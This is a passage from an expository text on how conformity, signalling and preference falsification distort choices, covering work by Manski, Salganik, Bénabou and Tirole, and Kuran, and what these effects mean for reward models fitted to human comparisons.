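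In *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria in Economies*, Bisin, Moro and Topa used survey data on teenage smoking and estimated strong interaction effects within schools and among friends. They also found that multiple equilibria were pervasive, so the same school could have sustained quite different smoking rates. Preference learning usually involves more than two possible answers. *Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* extends the model to any finite number of options, and the extended model also has several equilibria under some conditions.

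### Two communities with the same tastes

Suppose the towns of Easton and Weston have identical private tastes, with h = −0.05, and the same social weight, J = 1.5. If people ignored each other, 47.5% of each town would choose A, a slight lean towards B. But Easton has settled at m = 0.834 and Weston at m = −0.878, perhaps because a different option arrived first in each town.

| | Easton | Weston |
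|---|---|---|
| Private difference, 2h | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Social pull, 2Jm | +2.50 | −2.63 |
| Log-odds of choosing A | +2.40 | −2.73 |
| Share choosing A | 91.7% | 6.1% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to Easton's choices gives A a score 2.40 higher than B, although people in Easton privately prefer B by 0.10. The same model fitted to Weston's choices puts B ahead by 2.73. Anyone who took these scores for private tastes would conclude that people in the two towns want opposite things. Developers who then built a separate system for each town to respect local tastes would be responding to a difference that comes entirely from what the neighbours do.

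Pooling the towns hides the social pull, as it did with the teenagers' trousers. With equal numbers of comparisons from each town, 48.9% of the choices are for A, and the model estimates a difference of −0.04. This is close to the true private difference only because the two social pulls nearly cancel. If three quarters of the comparisons came from Easton, A's share would be 70.3% and the estimated difference would be +0.86.

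The separate scores predict behaviour well as long as m does not change. When a woman moves from Easton to Weston and starts to take her new neighbours as her standard, her chance of choosing A falls from 91.7% to 6.1%, even though h and J stay the same. A system that still relies on her old score will keep recommending A.

A whole town's average can also shift. Suppose a shortage of A temporarily lowers its share in Easton to 60%, and afterwards people respond each month to the previous month's average. The share then climbs back to 91.7%. If the shortage instead lowers it to 50%, the share keeps falling after supplies return, to 23% after five months and about 6% after ten. The threshold between recovery and decline is the unstable equilibrium, at roughly 55%. A reward model trained before the shortage can't reveal this threshold, because any combination of h and J that adds up to +2.40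 fits Easton's score equally well.

Recording m would help. A learner that knows both averages and assumes that the towns share h and J has two equations, 2(h + 0.834J) = 2.40 and 2(h − 0.878J) = −2.73, which give J ≈ 1.5 and h ≈ −0.05. But this solution depends on the assumption of shared tastes. The choices would be the same if J were zero and Easton's people just liked A while Weston's liked B.

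### The reflection problem

Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however often they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

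Members of a group may behave alike for at least three reasons. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) uses the example of a teenager deciding whether to drop out of school. She may be more likely to leave because her schoolmates are leaving, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. She may respond to her schoolmates' backgrounds, such as their families' incomes, regardless of what they decide, which is an exogenous effect. Or the pupils may not affect each other, and may make similar decisions because they have similar families or the same bad teachers. Economists call this a correlated effect.

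Even if a researcher could rule out correlated effects, choices alone might not be enough to distinguish the other two. Suppose a pupil's test score equals half the school's average score plus her own preparation, measured in points. In a school where average preparation is 30, the average score must be 60, since half of 60, plus 30, is 60. A pupil with a preparation of 40 then scores 70. Suppose instead that scores have no influence on each other, and that each pupil's score is the school's average preparation plus her own. The same pupil again scores 30 + 40 = 70, and the two accounts agree for every pupil in every school. Their predictions differ only when something changes. If a new teaching method doubles the effect of each pupil's own preparation on her score, this pupil's score rises to 140 on the first account, because her schoolmates' gains also raise it, and to 110 on the second.

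Manski also shows that a researcher who does not already know whose behaviour people watch cannot discover it from behaviour alone. Two researchers could have the same data on pupils' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If one assumes that pupils measure themselves against others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the claim that a pupil's achievement mirrors the group's and that ability has no effect of its own. If the other assumes that the reference group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and lets ability and ethnicity affect achievement directly, the data will fit the claim that pupils do not influence each other.

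Duesenberry's theory of saving led to a dispute of this kind. In 1957 Milton Friedman explained the same facts without assuming that neighbours influence saving. Families with high incomes in a given year include many having an unusually good year, and they save much of the windfall. Over decades the good and bad years average out, so the national saving rate need not rise. Manski cites this dispute as typical of a wider split, in which many economists treat apparent social influence as spurious and sociologists treat it as fundamental. He argues that the split persists because they cannot settle it with data on behaviour.

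In *Modeling Interdependent Consumer Preferences*, Sha Yang and Greg Allenby study car purchases with a statistical model. Part of each buyer's taste is a weighted average of the corresponding part of other buyers' tastes, multiplied by a number that measures how strong the interdependence is. If that number is zero, buyers' tastes are unrelated once the model has allowed for their recorded characteristics. Preferences in this model respond to other people's preferences, not just to their purchases as in Brock and Durlauf's model. Yang and Allenby linked buyers who lived near each other and, separately, buyers with similar demographic characteristics. Hill, Provost and Volinsky report in *Network-Based Marketing* that the geographic links explained purchases of Japanese cars better than the demographic ones did.

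Neighbours who buy the same make of car may be copying each other. They may also use the same dealer, drive the same roads, or have chosen the area for the same reasons. Yang and Allenby had no data on who talked to whom. Hill and colleagues had such data from a telecommunications company, and found that people who had communicated with an existing customer took up a new service at three to five times the rate of people the marketing team had picked by its usual methods. But friends also tend to be alike. In 2009, Sinan Aral and colleagues studied the spread of a mobile service among instant-messaging users and attributed more than half of the apparent contagion to this similarity.

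For some choices, a model can leave out social influence and still predict well. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, Daniel McFadden and his team forecast its use from commuters' individual characteristics and the cost and time of each journey. Gallo reports that the model predicted that 6.3% of a sample of 631 commuters would take BART, and that 6.2% did. The model was much worse at predicting which commuters would take it, and expected only about 11 of the 39 who did. Commuters may care little about how others travel, but the forecast's success doesn't prove this, because any stable social influence would have been included in the estimated tastes, as it is in Easton's scores.

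Manski recommends two further kinds of evidence. Experimenters can assign people to groups at random, so that similar people don't group themselves together, or control what each person learns about the others. Researchers can also ask people why they chose as they did and what they believe others do. This matters because people can't respond to a group average they don't know, and studies of behaviour often just assume they know it.

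### Music Lab

The best-known experiment of this kind investigated why experts routinely fail to predict hit songs, even though hits are so much more successful than average songs that they seem to be much better. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After listening to a song, they rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

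The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent condition, in which they saw only the names of the bands and songs. They randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. A real market has only one history, but this design showed how the same songs did in eight groups of similar people. Because assignment was random, shared tastes and circumstances could not explain lasting differences between the worlds.

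Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants who saw download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most popular at the top. In both versions, success was more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's market share also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the songs were ranked by popularity.

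Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent condition, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. The researchers concluded that, under social influence, "markets do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". They expected the influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews, than in their experiment, where participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

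*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment, tested what happens when people are wrong about m. Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false counts to some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, much as a town pushed past the unstable equilibrium keeps moving to the other side. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people who saw the inverted counts downloaded fewer songs overall.

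These experiments establish that people's choices depend on earlier choices, but they are weaker evidence that their tastes do. Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2012 and separated the decision to listen from the decision to download. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but once they had listened to a song, its popularity did not materially affect whether they downloaded it. In Manski's terms, the participants seem to have used the counts as information about what was worth hearing, rather than wanting a song because others had it. A learner trained only on downloads would misjudge the songs under either explanation, but it could correct most of the error if it also had data on which songs each person had heard.

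### Conforming to some people and differing from others

A model with a single J treats everyone as responding to everyone else in the same way, so it leaves out a teenager who copies his friends and avoids whatever his parents wear. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) replaces J with a table of weights, one for each group's response to each group. Members of one group conform to another when the weight is positive and try to differ from it when the weight is negative.

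Suppose two equally large groups have no private taste (h = 0). Each member gives their own group's average choice a weight of 0.9 and the other group's a weight of −0.6. One group settles on A and the other on B, with about 93% agreement inside each. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the group that prefers A gives a difference of about +2.6. But this strong preference depends on the other group's presence. If the other group moved away, the only remaining weight would be 0.9, which is too weak to sustain a majority, and the group that preferred A would drift back to an even split.

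Some combinations of weights have no stable outcome. If a fashionable set wants to differ from the general public, and the public wants to copy the fashionable set, then with strong enough weights each group's change gives the other a reason to change again. Trouser widths, for example, keep changing, and a score fitted to one season's choices is out of date by the next.

Volpe applied the model to Project STAR, an experiment that began in 1985 and randomly assigned more than 6,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee to classrooms. The outcome was whether a pupil scored in the top half of the state in reading or mathematics. Boys responded more strongly than girls to the expected performance of the boys in their class, and girls responded more strongly than boys to that of the girls. Volpe also applied the model to data on deworming treatment in Kenyan schools, where pupils again conformed more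 to peers of similar age and gender, and the youngest pupils did so most.

Comparing pupils in the same classroom cancels out anything that affects the whole class, such as a good teacher, but it also removes the information needed to estimate each group's response on its own. The estimates measure only the differences between groups' responses. The Tennessee results therefore show that boys and girls respond differently, but not that boys try to differ from girls. Test scores also depend on ability and effort, so they are less direct evidence about preferences than choices between songs or cars.

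Volpe notes that choices between two options avoid one part of the reflection problem. Because of the S-shaped curve, the group average is no longer a simple multiple of the group's characteristics, as it was in the test-score example, so researchers can begin to separate the effects of the two. But unless they make further assumptions, unmeasured influences on the whole group still prevent them from estimating the full strength of conformity. Small groups add a different error, because the observed average is a noisy measure of the average that people expected. In Volpe's simulations, a standard method overstated the true social weight of 0.5 by a factor of five in groups of 100 and a factor of two in groups of 500. Volpe corrects for this by splitting each group at random and using one half's average to remove the noise from the other's.

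### The same choices with different effects on welfare

A learner that overcomes all these obstacles and estimates J correctly can predict how many people will choose A under a new policy, but it may still be unable to tell whether the policy leaves them better off. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019) show this for subsidies for mosquito nets in rural Kenya in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*.

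A household may be more likely to buy a mosquito net when its neighbours do, for example because it wants to fit in or because it fears that their nets will drive mosquitoes towards homes without one. Suppose that either motive alone would raise the value of buying relative to not buying by one unit once most of a village has nets. If the motive is fitting in, each household that buys gains a unit and the others lose nothing. If the motive is fear of mosquitoes, each household without a net loses a unit and the others gain nothing from their neighbours' nets. In a village where 70 households buy and 30 do not, the spillover is worth +70 in the first case and −30 in the second, even though the purchases are the same.

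Bhattacharya and colleagues used data from an experiment that varied the price of nets to estimate the effects of subsidies for poorer households. Households that did not qualify could lose from the subsidy, which a model without social influence rules out by assumption. The total effect on welfare could be positive or negative for the same estimate of the social weight, so purchases alone gave only upper and lower bounds. Getting a single figure requires an assumption that purchases can't test, for example that neighbours' nets affect only the households that buy. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest surveying people's beliefs to separate the motives.

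The same ambiguity affects Easton. In Brock and Durlauf's version of conformity, agreeing with the majority raises a person's payoff and disagreeing lowers it by the same amount. In another common version, which Volpe notes leads to the same choices, the social part of the payoff is never positive, and it falls with the square of the distance between a person's choice and the average. Compared with an Easton split evenly between A and B, the social part of the payoff in Brock and Durlauf's version is 1.25 higher for someone who chooses A and 1.25 lower for someone who chooses B. In the other version, it is 0.73 higher for someone who chooses A and 1.77 lower for someone who chooses B. The gap between the two options is 2.50 in both versions, and people's choices reveal only this gap. Other evidence is needed to learn how much the 8% who still choose B suffer from living among people who disagree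 with them.

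## Choosing in order to show others who one is

In 2006 the marketing researchers Katherine White and Darren Dahl reported that men were less likely to choose a ten-ounce steak when it was labelled "ladies' cut", especially if they thought other people would see their choice. The meat was the same, but the label changed what ordering it would suggest about them. A signalling motive is a reason to choose an option based on what the choice shows others about the chooser.

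In Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity, people benefit directly from agreeing with the majority, regardless of what others infer about them. For example, drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else even when nobody knows who they are. Someone with a signalling motive cares about other people's choices because they affect what an audience will conclude from hers, so the value of a choice depends on who else makes it and who sees it. A tweed jacket suggests that its wearer is a professor if only professors wear them, but it suggests much less once estate agents wear them too.

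Wanting to show others who one is can lead people to copy one another or to stand apart. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2021) model people whose choices an evaluator will see. If the evaluator will pick out someone unlike herself to punish, it is best to blend in. If she will pick out someone like herself to reward, it can be better to join a minority, provided that the decision is difficult and the minority is small.

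### Why paying for a good deed can reduce it

Rewards sometimes discourage the behaviour they are meant to encourage. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found, for example, that schoolchildren collecting for charity brought in less money when they earned a reward for their results. In 2006 Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explained such cases with a model in which a person chooses how much to contribute, a, and receives

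v·a + w·y·a − C(a) + x·(p·E[v] − q·E[w])

- v·a is the intrinsic value of contributing, where v measures how much she cares about the cause or enjoys giving.
- w·y·a is the material reward, where y is the payment per unit and w is how much she values money.
- C(a) is the cost in time, effort or discomfort.
- The rest is reputation. E[v] and E[w] are observers' best estimates of v and w, given her contribution and the payment. The weights p and q measure how much she wants to look generous and to avoid looking greedy, and x is how visible her contribution is.

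Observers see a person's contribution but not the motives behind it. An unpaid blood donor probably cares about patients or wants people to think so, but a donor who gets $50 may just want the money. A reward therefore raises the material payoff but makes the contribution weaker evidence of generosity.

Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much a reward weakens contributing as a sign of generosity. Suppose generosity and greed are unrelated, each follows a bell curve, and everyone cares equally about reputation. When someone contributes more than average, observers attribute a share 1/(1 + s²y²) of her extra motivation to generosity, where y is the size of the reward and s is how widely people vary in greed divided by how widely they vary in generosity. If people vary equally in both, the share is 100% without a reward, 50% when y is 1 and 20% when y is 2.

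Contributions fall if this loss outweighs the attraction of the money. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, s is 0.2 and people care a great deal about looking generous. Without a reward, they contribute an average of 48 units, 44 of them for the sake of reputation. A reward of 1 raises the average to 49.3, but a reward of 7 lowers it to 39.9. The average doesn't pass 48 again until the reward reaches about 12.7. If people also dislike looking greedy, even a tiny reward can reduce contributions, because it turns taking part from a sacrifice into a way to make a profit.

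Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson's experiment with 238 potential blood donors fits this account. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men were willing to join a donor programme. With a payment of about $7, the share fell to 30% among women and rose to 37% among men, though the change for men was not statistically significant. When participants could pass the money on to a cancer charity, the shares were 53% and 33%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more about appearing compassionate, but the experiment didn't measure this. The groups were also small, averaging about 40 people for each combination of sex and payment. In 1973 William Upton found that paying for blood brought in new donors, but that people who had regularly given for free donated less. In the model, too, a reward attracts people who care more about money and can put off some of the more generous ones.

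People's choices also depend on how visible they are. Postal voting made voting easier in Switzerland, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Patricia Funk found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes. Publicity has limits as a way to encourage good deeds, because observers start to suspect that people do them for show. If people differ in how much they care about their image and visibility is already high, making a deed eight times as visible only doubles the extra contributions that reputation produces.

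People can also be their own audience. They often remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later judge their own character by their actions. The same formula describes this self-signalling if the person's own later estimates replace the observers' estimates. In an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues, participants could choose not to find out how their decisions affected others. Many who had otherwise acted generously chose not to know and then acted selfishly, perhaps because a selfish choice made in ignorance damages one's self-image less.

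Reputation can also make people's choices depend on one another, even if nobody wants to conform. Suppose generosity runs from 0 to 1 and is skewed so that few people have very low values. If only the most generous take part in a good cause, their average generosity is about a third of a point higher than everyone else's. If nearly everyone takes part, only the least generous stay out, and the gap is about two thirds. The gap widens as more people join, which gives the rest a stronger reputational reason to join too. If people care enough about reputation, a community can therefore settle at either nearly full participation or almost none. If very generous people are rare instead, the gap shrinks as more people join, so a heroic act would lose its distinction if it became common.

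### Why people with different tastes act alike

Bénabou and Tirole's donors all want to look as generous as possible. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) studies people who also want esteem for the character that others infer from their actions, but who are esteemed most when they seem close to the mainstream. If they care enough about esteem, many follow the same rigid standard even though their private tastes differ.

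*Social Norms and Naïve Beliefs* (Patel and Cartwright, 2009) gives a numerical example in which workers' ideal working days are spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours. A worker with ideal t who works h hours loses (h − t)² for departing from her ideal. She also loses E × (10 − b)², where b is the ideal that others attribute to her and E is how much she cares about esteem. Observers may think someone with a low ideal is lazy and someone with a high ideal neglects their family.

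With E = 0.25, a worker whose ideal is 5 hours works 6.5. Everyone shifts towards the middle, but people with different ideals still work different hours, so observers can infer each person's ideal. With E = 1.25, one possible outcome is that everybody with an ideal of 2 hours or more, 90% of the workforce, works exactly 10.5 hours, although that is not the most admired number of hours.

A worker whose ideal is 10 hours can do better by working the norm than by working 10. Nobody else works 10 hours in this outcome, so observers would have to guess what kind of person does. The workers most tempted to work less than the norm are those with the lowest ideals. If observers therefore assume her ideal is 2, she would lose 64 points of esteem, compared with an average of 28 for people at the norm. Multiplied by 1.25, that 36-point difference becomes 45 points, while working her ideal hours would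 save her only a quarter of a point.

This argument depends heavily on the observers' guess. Patel and Cartwright point out that people often take behaviour at face value and underestimate the social pressure behind it. Such observers would assume that someone who works 10 hours likes working 10 hours. She would then receive the most esteem possible and would do better to leave the norm. Patel and Cartwright show that the more observers reason this way, the harder a norm is to sustain.

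Ninety percent of these workers picked 10.5 hours over every alternative, so a program that learned from their choices would infer a strong shared taste for 10.5 hours. More data on hours wouldn't reveal that the ideals of this 90% range from 2 to 20 hours, because those workers all behave identically.

### A wristband and a vote

If people use their belongings to show who they are, they should sometimes give up things they like once the wrong people adopt them. Berger and Heath (2008), in *Who Drives Divergence*, tested this at Stanford University with yellow Livestrong wristbands, which supported cancer awareness. Research assistants sold the bands to 38 students in one dormitory and 38 in another across campus. A week later they sold 36 in a third dormitory, next to the first, which had an academic focus and was known for housing "geeks". Before and after this later sale, other assistants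 asked students in the first two dormitories, in an apparently unrelated survey, whether they had recently worn the band.

The number of students wearing the band fell by 32% in the dormitory beside the academic "geeks", but by only 6% in the one across campus. Boredom with the band should have affected both dormitories equally. The students saw the geeks as different from themselves, but didn't dislike them. However, the evidence is thin, because the result was only just statistically significant in a test on 36 students. Berger and Heath also acknowledge that students might simply have disliked sharing the band with more people.

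Their next experiment was better designed to rule that out. They had 76 undergraduates read articles, and in the main conditions one article named either undergraduates or graduate students as the campus's biggest eaters of junk food. The participants then made choices in a mock shop, for example between an apple and a brownie. Those who had read about graduate students chose less junk food when others could see what they picked, but the article made no significant difference when they chose in private.

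In *Where Consumers Diverge From Others*, Berger and Heath report that people avoid the majority's choices more in music and hairstyles than in backpacks and stereos. To show who someone is, a choice must be both different and understood by its audience. Heath (2006) notes that European clubbers could have set themselves apart by liking pre-teen pop, but hardly anyone would have learned from that who they were.

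DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016), in *Voting to Tell Others*, estimated how much money it is worth to people to tell others that they voted. In 2011 they visited 13,197 households near Chicago, using official records to choose homes where all or none of the registered voters had voted in the 2010 congressional election. The day before the visit, some households received a flyer announcing a survey, and others received a flyer that also said the survey would be about whether they had voted. Among non-voting households, mentioning the vote reduced the share that opened the door by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. This drop was comparable in size to the effect of a $10 payment for taking part. Voting households were no more likely to answer the door when they knew the topic, except those registered as Republicans, whose party had done well in the election.

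Surveyors then offered half the respondents an incentive to say they had not voted, either eight minutes off a ten-minute survey or an extra $5. Without the incentive, 46% of non-voters falsely said they had voted, and with it the share was 12 percentage points lower. More than 85% of voters offered the incentive still said they had voted.

From these responses, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that being seen as a voter rather than a non-voter is worth about $7 each time someone asks, and that avoiding a lie about it is worth about the same. This motive can affect turnout only if people dislike lying, since otherwise they could stay at home and claim to have voted. On average, respondents recalled being asked about five times, which makes voting to tell others worth $18 to voters and $13 to non-voters. Respondents mostly wanted to avoid shame, and even voters on average preferred not to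 be asked.

The model predicts that turnout, which was 60%, would fall by only 1.9 points if nobody ever asked people whether they had voted. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much people's other reasons for voting vary, which the study could measure only very imprecisely. DellaVigna and colleagues also tested the effect directly before two elections, using flyers that told people researchers would later ask whether they had voted. Turnout was higher with these flyers than with a simple reminder, by 1.3 points in 2010 and 0.1 points in 2012, but neither difference was statistically significant. Friends and relatives may exert more pressure than a researcher at the door. But even a motive worth $18 will rarely decide whether someone votes if their other reasons are much stronger.

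### Three reasons for the same click

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell and gets two answers, one in plain English and one that quotes Sallust, uses a few Latin terms and mentions a dispute between historians. He clicks on the scholarly one, and the reward model learns to score that style higher.

He may want depth, he may want to look learned, or he may want to think of himself as learned. The click is the same in each case, but if he otherwise finds plain prose easier to read, his later choices should differ:

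| Motive | Alone, if nobody will ever know | Once every chatbot writes this way |
|---|---|---|
| Wants depth | Learned answer | Learned answer |
| Wants to look learned | Plain answer | Plain answer |
| Wants to think of himself as learned | Learned answer | Plain answer |

If he wants depth, he chooses the learned answer for its content, regardless of who is watching or how other chatbots write. If he wants to look learned, perhaps because he plans to repeat the answer to colleagues, it is useless to him when nobody will hear it. It also stops being useful once everyone's chatbot quotes Sallust, because his colleagues can then infer only that he has a chatbot. If he wants to think of himself as learned, the answer works even when he is alone, until the style becomes so common that he can't learn anything about himself from choosing it.

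These predictions are less clear-cut in practice. A user who wants deep answers but can't judge depth himself may take Latin as evidence of it. He will then give up Latin once it is too common to indicate depth, as will the user who wants to think of himself as learned. While Latin is still rare, offering a plain answer that he knows is equally deep would help to distinguish the two motives. The user who wants to look learned may also stick with Latin after it becomes common, if plain answers have come to look ignorant.

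Training on the clicks can itself make the style common. Suppose the scholarly style loses 0.5 points because users find it harder to read, but gains 1.5 points for its value as a signal. It then scores 1 point higher than the alternative, so under the Bradley–Terry formula 73% of users choose it. The reward model learns this difference, and training makes the chatbot use the style more often. If the style becomes so common that it no longer signals anything, only 38% of users would choose it, but the reward model would still score it 1 point higher.

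### Removing the audience

One possible remedy is to record people's choices in private and treat these as their real preferences. Private choices often differ from public ones. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, found that people changed their offers depending on whether the receiver would infer that the offer came from them.

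Removing the audience works well when the signal is a means to something else. Suppose a student wants both brownies and friends, but refuses brownies in public so that potential friends won't get the wrong idea about her. Her private choices reveal which snack she prefers, and a learner can treat friendship as a separate goal. A user who wants to look learned only to get a promotion is probably best served by plain explanations for himself and a learned style for the memos his boss will read.

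But even in private, people choose partly to maintain their self-image, so their clicks can't show whether they want depth or want to think of themselves as learned. In an anonymous survey, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson asked roughly 1,300 people what mattered to them in a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top and status near the bottom, but nearly reversed the order when asked what their neighbours cared about. They may have been protecting their self-image, or they may have misjudged their neighbours.

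A private choice is also not necessarily closer to what someone really wants. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that recommendation algorithms trained on users' behaviour often frustrate users' second-order desires, the ones they endorse on reflection. A student who eats a brownie alone may wish she had taken the apple, as she would have in company. Edelman and colleagues make a related objection to proposals for "laundered" preferences, which try to remove distortions from people's choices. They argue that deciding which influences count as distortions requires a judgement about what is good for people, which can't be inferred from the choices themselves.

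The remedy of removing the audience fails when the person wants recognition. Suppose a veteran would love to receive a medal at a public ceremony, but wouldn't care about getting the same medal by post on condition that he kept it secret. His indifference to the secret medal doesn't show that he never really wanted the public one, because secrecy removes the honour he wanted.

A student who is the first in her family to attend university may choose scholarly-sounding answers because she wants her teachers to recognise her as a scholar, and she may value that recognition for its own sake. If she chooses plain prose in private, a system that learned only from her private clicks would never help her write in the way her teachers recognise as scholarly. Comparing her public and private choices would show how strongly recognition affects them, but not whether she wants it for itself or as a means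 to good marks. The simplest way to find out is to ask her, but her answer may also depend on how she wants to be seen by whoever hears it.

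## When public answers differ from private ones

The non-voters near Chicago who claimed to have voted were misreporting what they had done. People also misreport what they want and believe, for reasons that social scientists describe with three terms:

| | What the speaker privately holds | Whom the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | A different preference | People who might reward or punish the speaker |
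| Social desirability bias | A less flattering truth | Whoever is asking, and sometimes the speaker |
| Expressive responding | A different belief, or none, but a sincere loyalty | The speaker's own side, or the speaker's own satisfaction |

Preference falsification occurs when perceived social pressure leads someone to publicly state a preference that differs from their private one. For example, a teacher who dislikes the school uniform may praise it at a staff meeting because the head is fond of it. If she kept quiet instead, she would be censoring herself but not falsifying her preference.

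Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. A patient who has ten drinks a week may tell his doctor that he has two, even though nobody is threatening him. The direction of the bias can depend on who is answering. Men tend to overstate their number of sexual partners, while women tend to understate theirs. Some people also deceive themselves and would give the same flattering answer anonymously.

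Expressive responding means answering a question to support a side rather than to report a belief. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's, and asked which showed more people. Among Trump voters, 15% picked the visibly emptier photo, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Most of the 15% presumably saw the empty spaces but wanted to support Trump. People also sincerely adopt their party's opinions, in which case their answers do report what they believe.

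### Why public opinion can change suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone, including the revolutionaries. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled in January 1979, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

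In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference between 0 (keep the present order) and 1 (replace it), and publicly backs one side or the other. Backing a side brings a reputational benefit, which grows with the share of people who publicly back it, and an integrity benefit, which is larger the closer the public position is to the private one. The model leaves the merits of the two orders out of this decision because one person's public position is unlikely to determine which order wins.

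Let S be the share of people expected to back change. Suppose backing change is worth S + x to a person, and backing the present order is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person then backs change once S reaches a threshold of 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.8 will back change once they expect 20% of others to, while someone with x = 0.3 will wait until they expect 70% to.

Suppose ten teachers vote each month, by a show of hands, on whether to abolish the school uniform. Each teacher has a threshold, which is the number of votes for abolition the month before that would lead them to vote for it too. Kuran used the same ten thresholds in a 1991 paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

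| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Finn | Gita | Hugo | Ivy | Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private preference for abolition | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Votes for abolition needed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Ann votes for abolition even if nobody else does. Everyone else needs to see at least two votes for abolition first, so the teachers vote nine to one to keep the uniform every month. Then Ben sees a pupil sent home for wearing the wrong socks, and his private preference rises from 0.8 to 0.9. He now needs to see only one vote for abolition, so he joins Ann. Cara sees their two votes and joins the following month, which is enough for Dev to join a month later. One more teacher joins each month until the vote is nine to one for abolition, with only Jack voting to keep the uniform.

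The average private preference rose from 0.53 to 0.54. A secret ballot would have been close before and after, with five teachers leaning towards abolition, four against and Finn undecided. Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve hid their wish for change at first, and by the end Gita, Hugo and Ivy were voting to abolish a uniform they would rather have kept. A Bradley–Terry model would put the uniform 2.2 points ahead if fitted to the early votes, and abolition 2.2 points ahead if fitted to the late ones.

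If Ann had needed even one companion, Ben's change of heart would have had no effect, because neither would have gone first. Kuran makes this point against theories in which discontent leads automatically to revolt. He cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

The model is hard to test on past revolutions because people hide their private preferences beforehand, and their later accounts of them are unreliable. Once the Shah had gone, Iranians who had liked him had good reason to say they never did. Actions can also mislead. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that a man who joins a riot against the government reveals only that he preferred joining to staying out. He may have joined because he thought staying out was dangerous.

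### Measuring what people hide

The simplest way to uncover a hidden preference is to ask anonymously. People generally admit to more behaviour that others disapprove of in anonymous surveys than in interviews, but only if they trust the promise of anonymity. Assurances of confidentiality can even make some people suspicious.

A list experiment gives people more privacy by asking how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Suppose researchers want to know how many of a firm's employees would like to join a union. They give 500 randomly chosen employees three unrelated statements, such as "I would like longer lunch breaks", and ask only how many they agree with. Another 500, also chosen at random, get the same three statements plus "I would like to join a union". If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, the difference of 0.7 comes from the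 added statement, so about 70% of employees want to join. If only 50% say so when the firm asks them directly, about 20% of employees are hiding it.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question to all 1,000 employees. An employee who agrees with all four statements also reveals his answer to the sensitive one. Because the method estimates only the share of a group, developers could use it to check whether annotators as a whole lean one way, but not to correct an individual annotator's choice.

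Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers, but only when they can check the answers. They can't check a preference this way, so they instead put something at stake in the choice, such as money that people give up if they act on their stated preference.

### Saudi men's views on women working

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, combined these methods in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% had a wife working outside the home. An observer might easily conclude that most of the other husbands opposed their wives doing so.

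In October 2017, the researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 for the main experiment, held at a hotel in Riyadh in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could see his neighbour's screen, and the researchers recorded only the last three digits of each man's phone number with his views. 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many of the others in the room agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, although the average man knew about half the people in the room.

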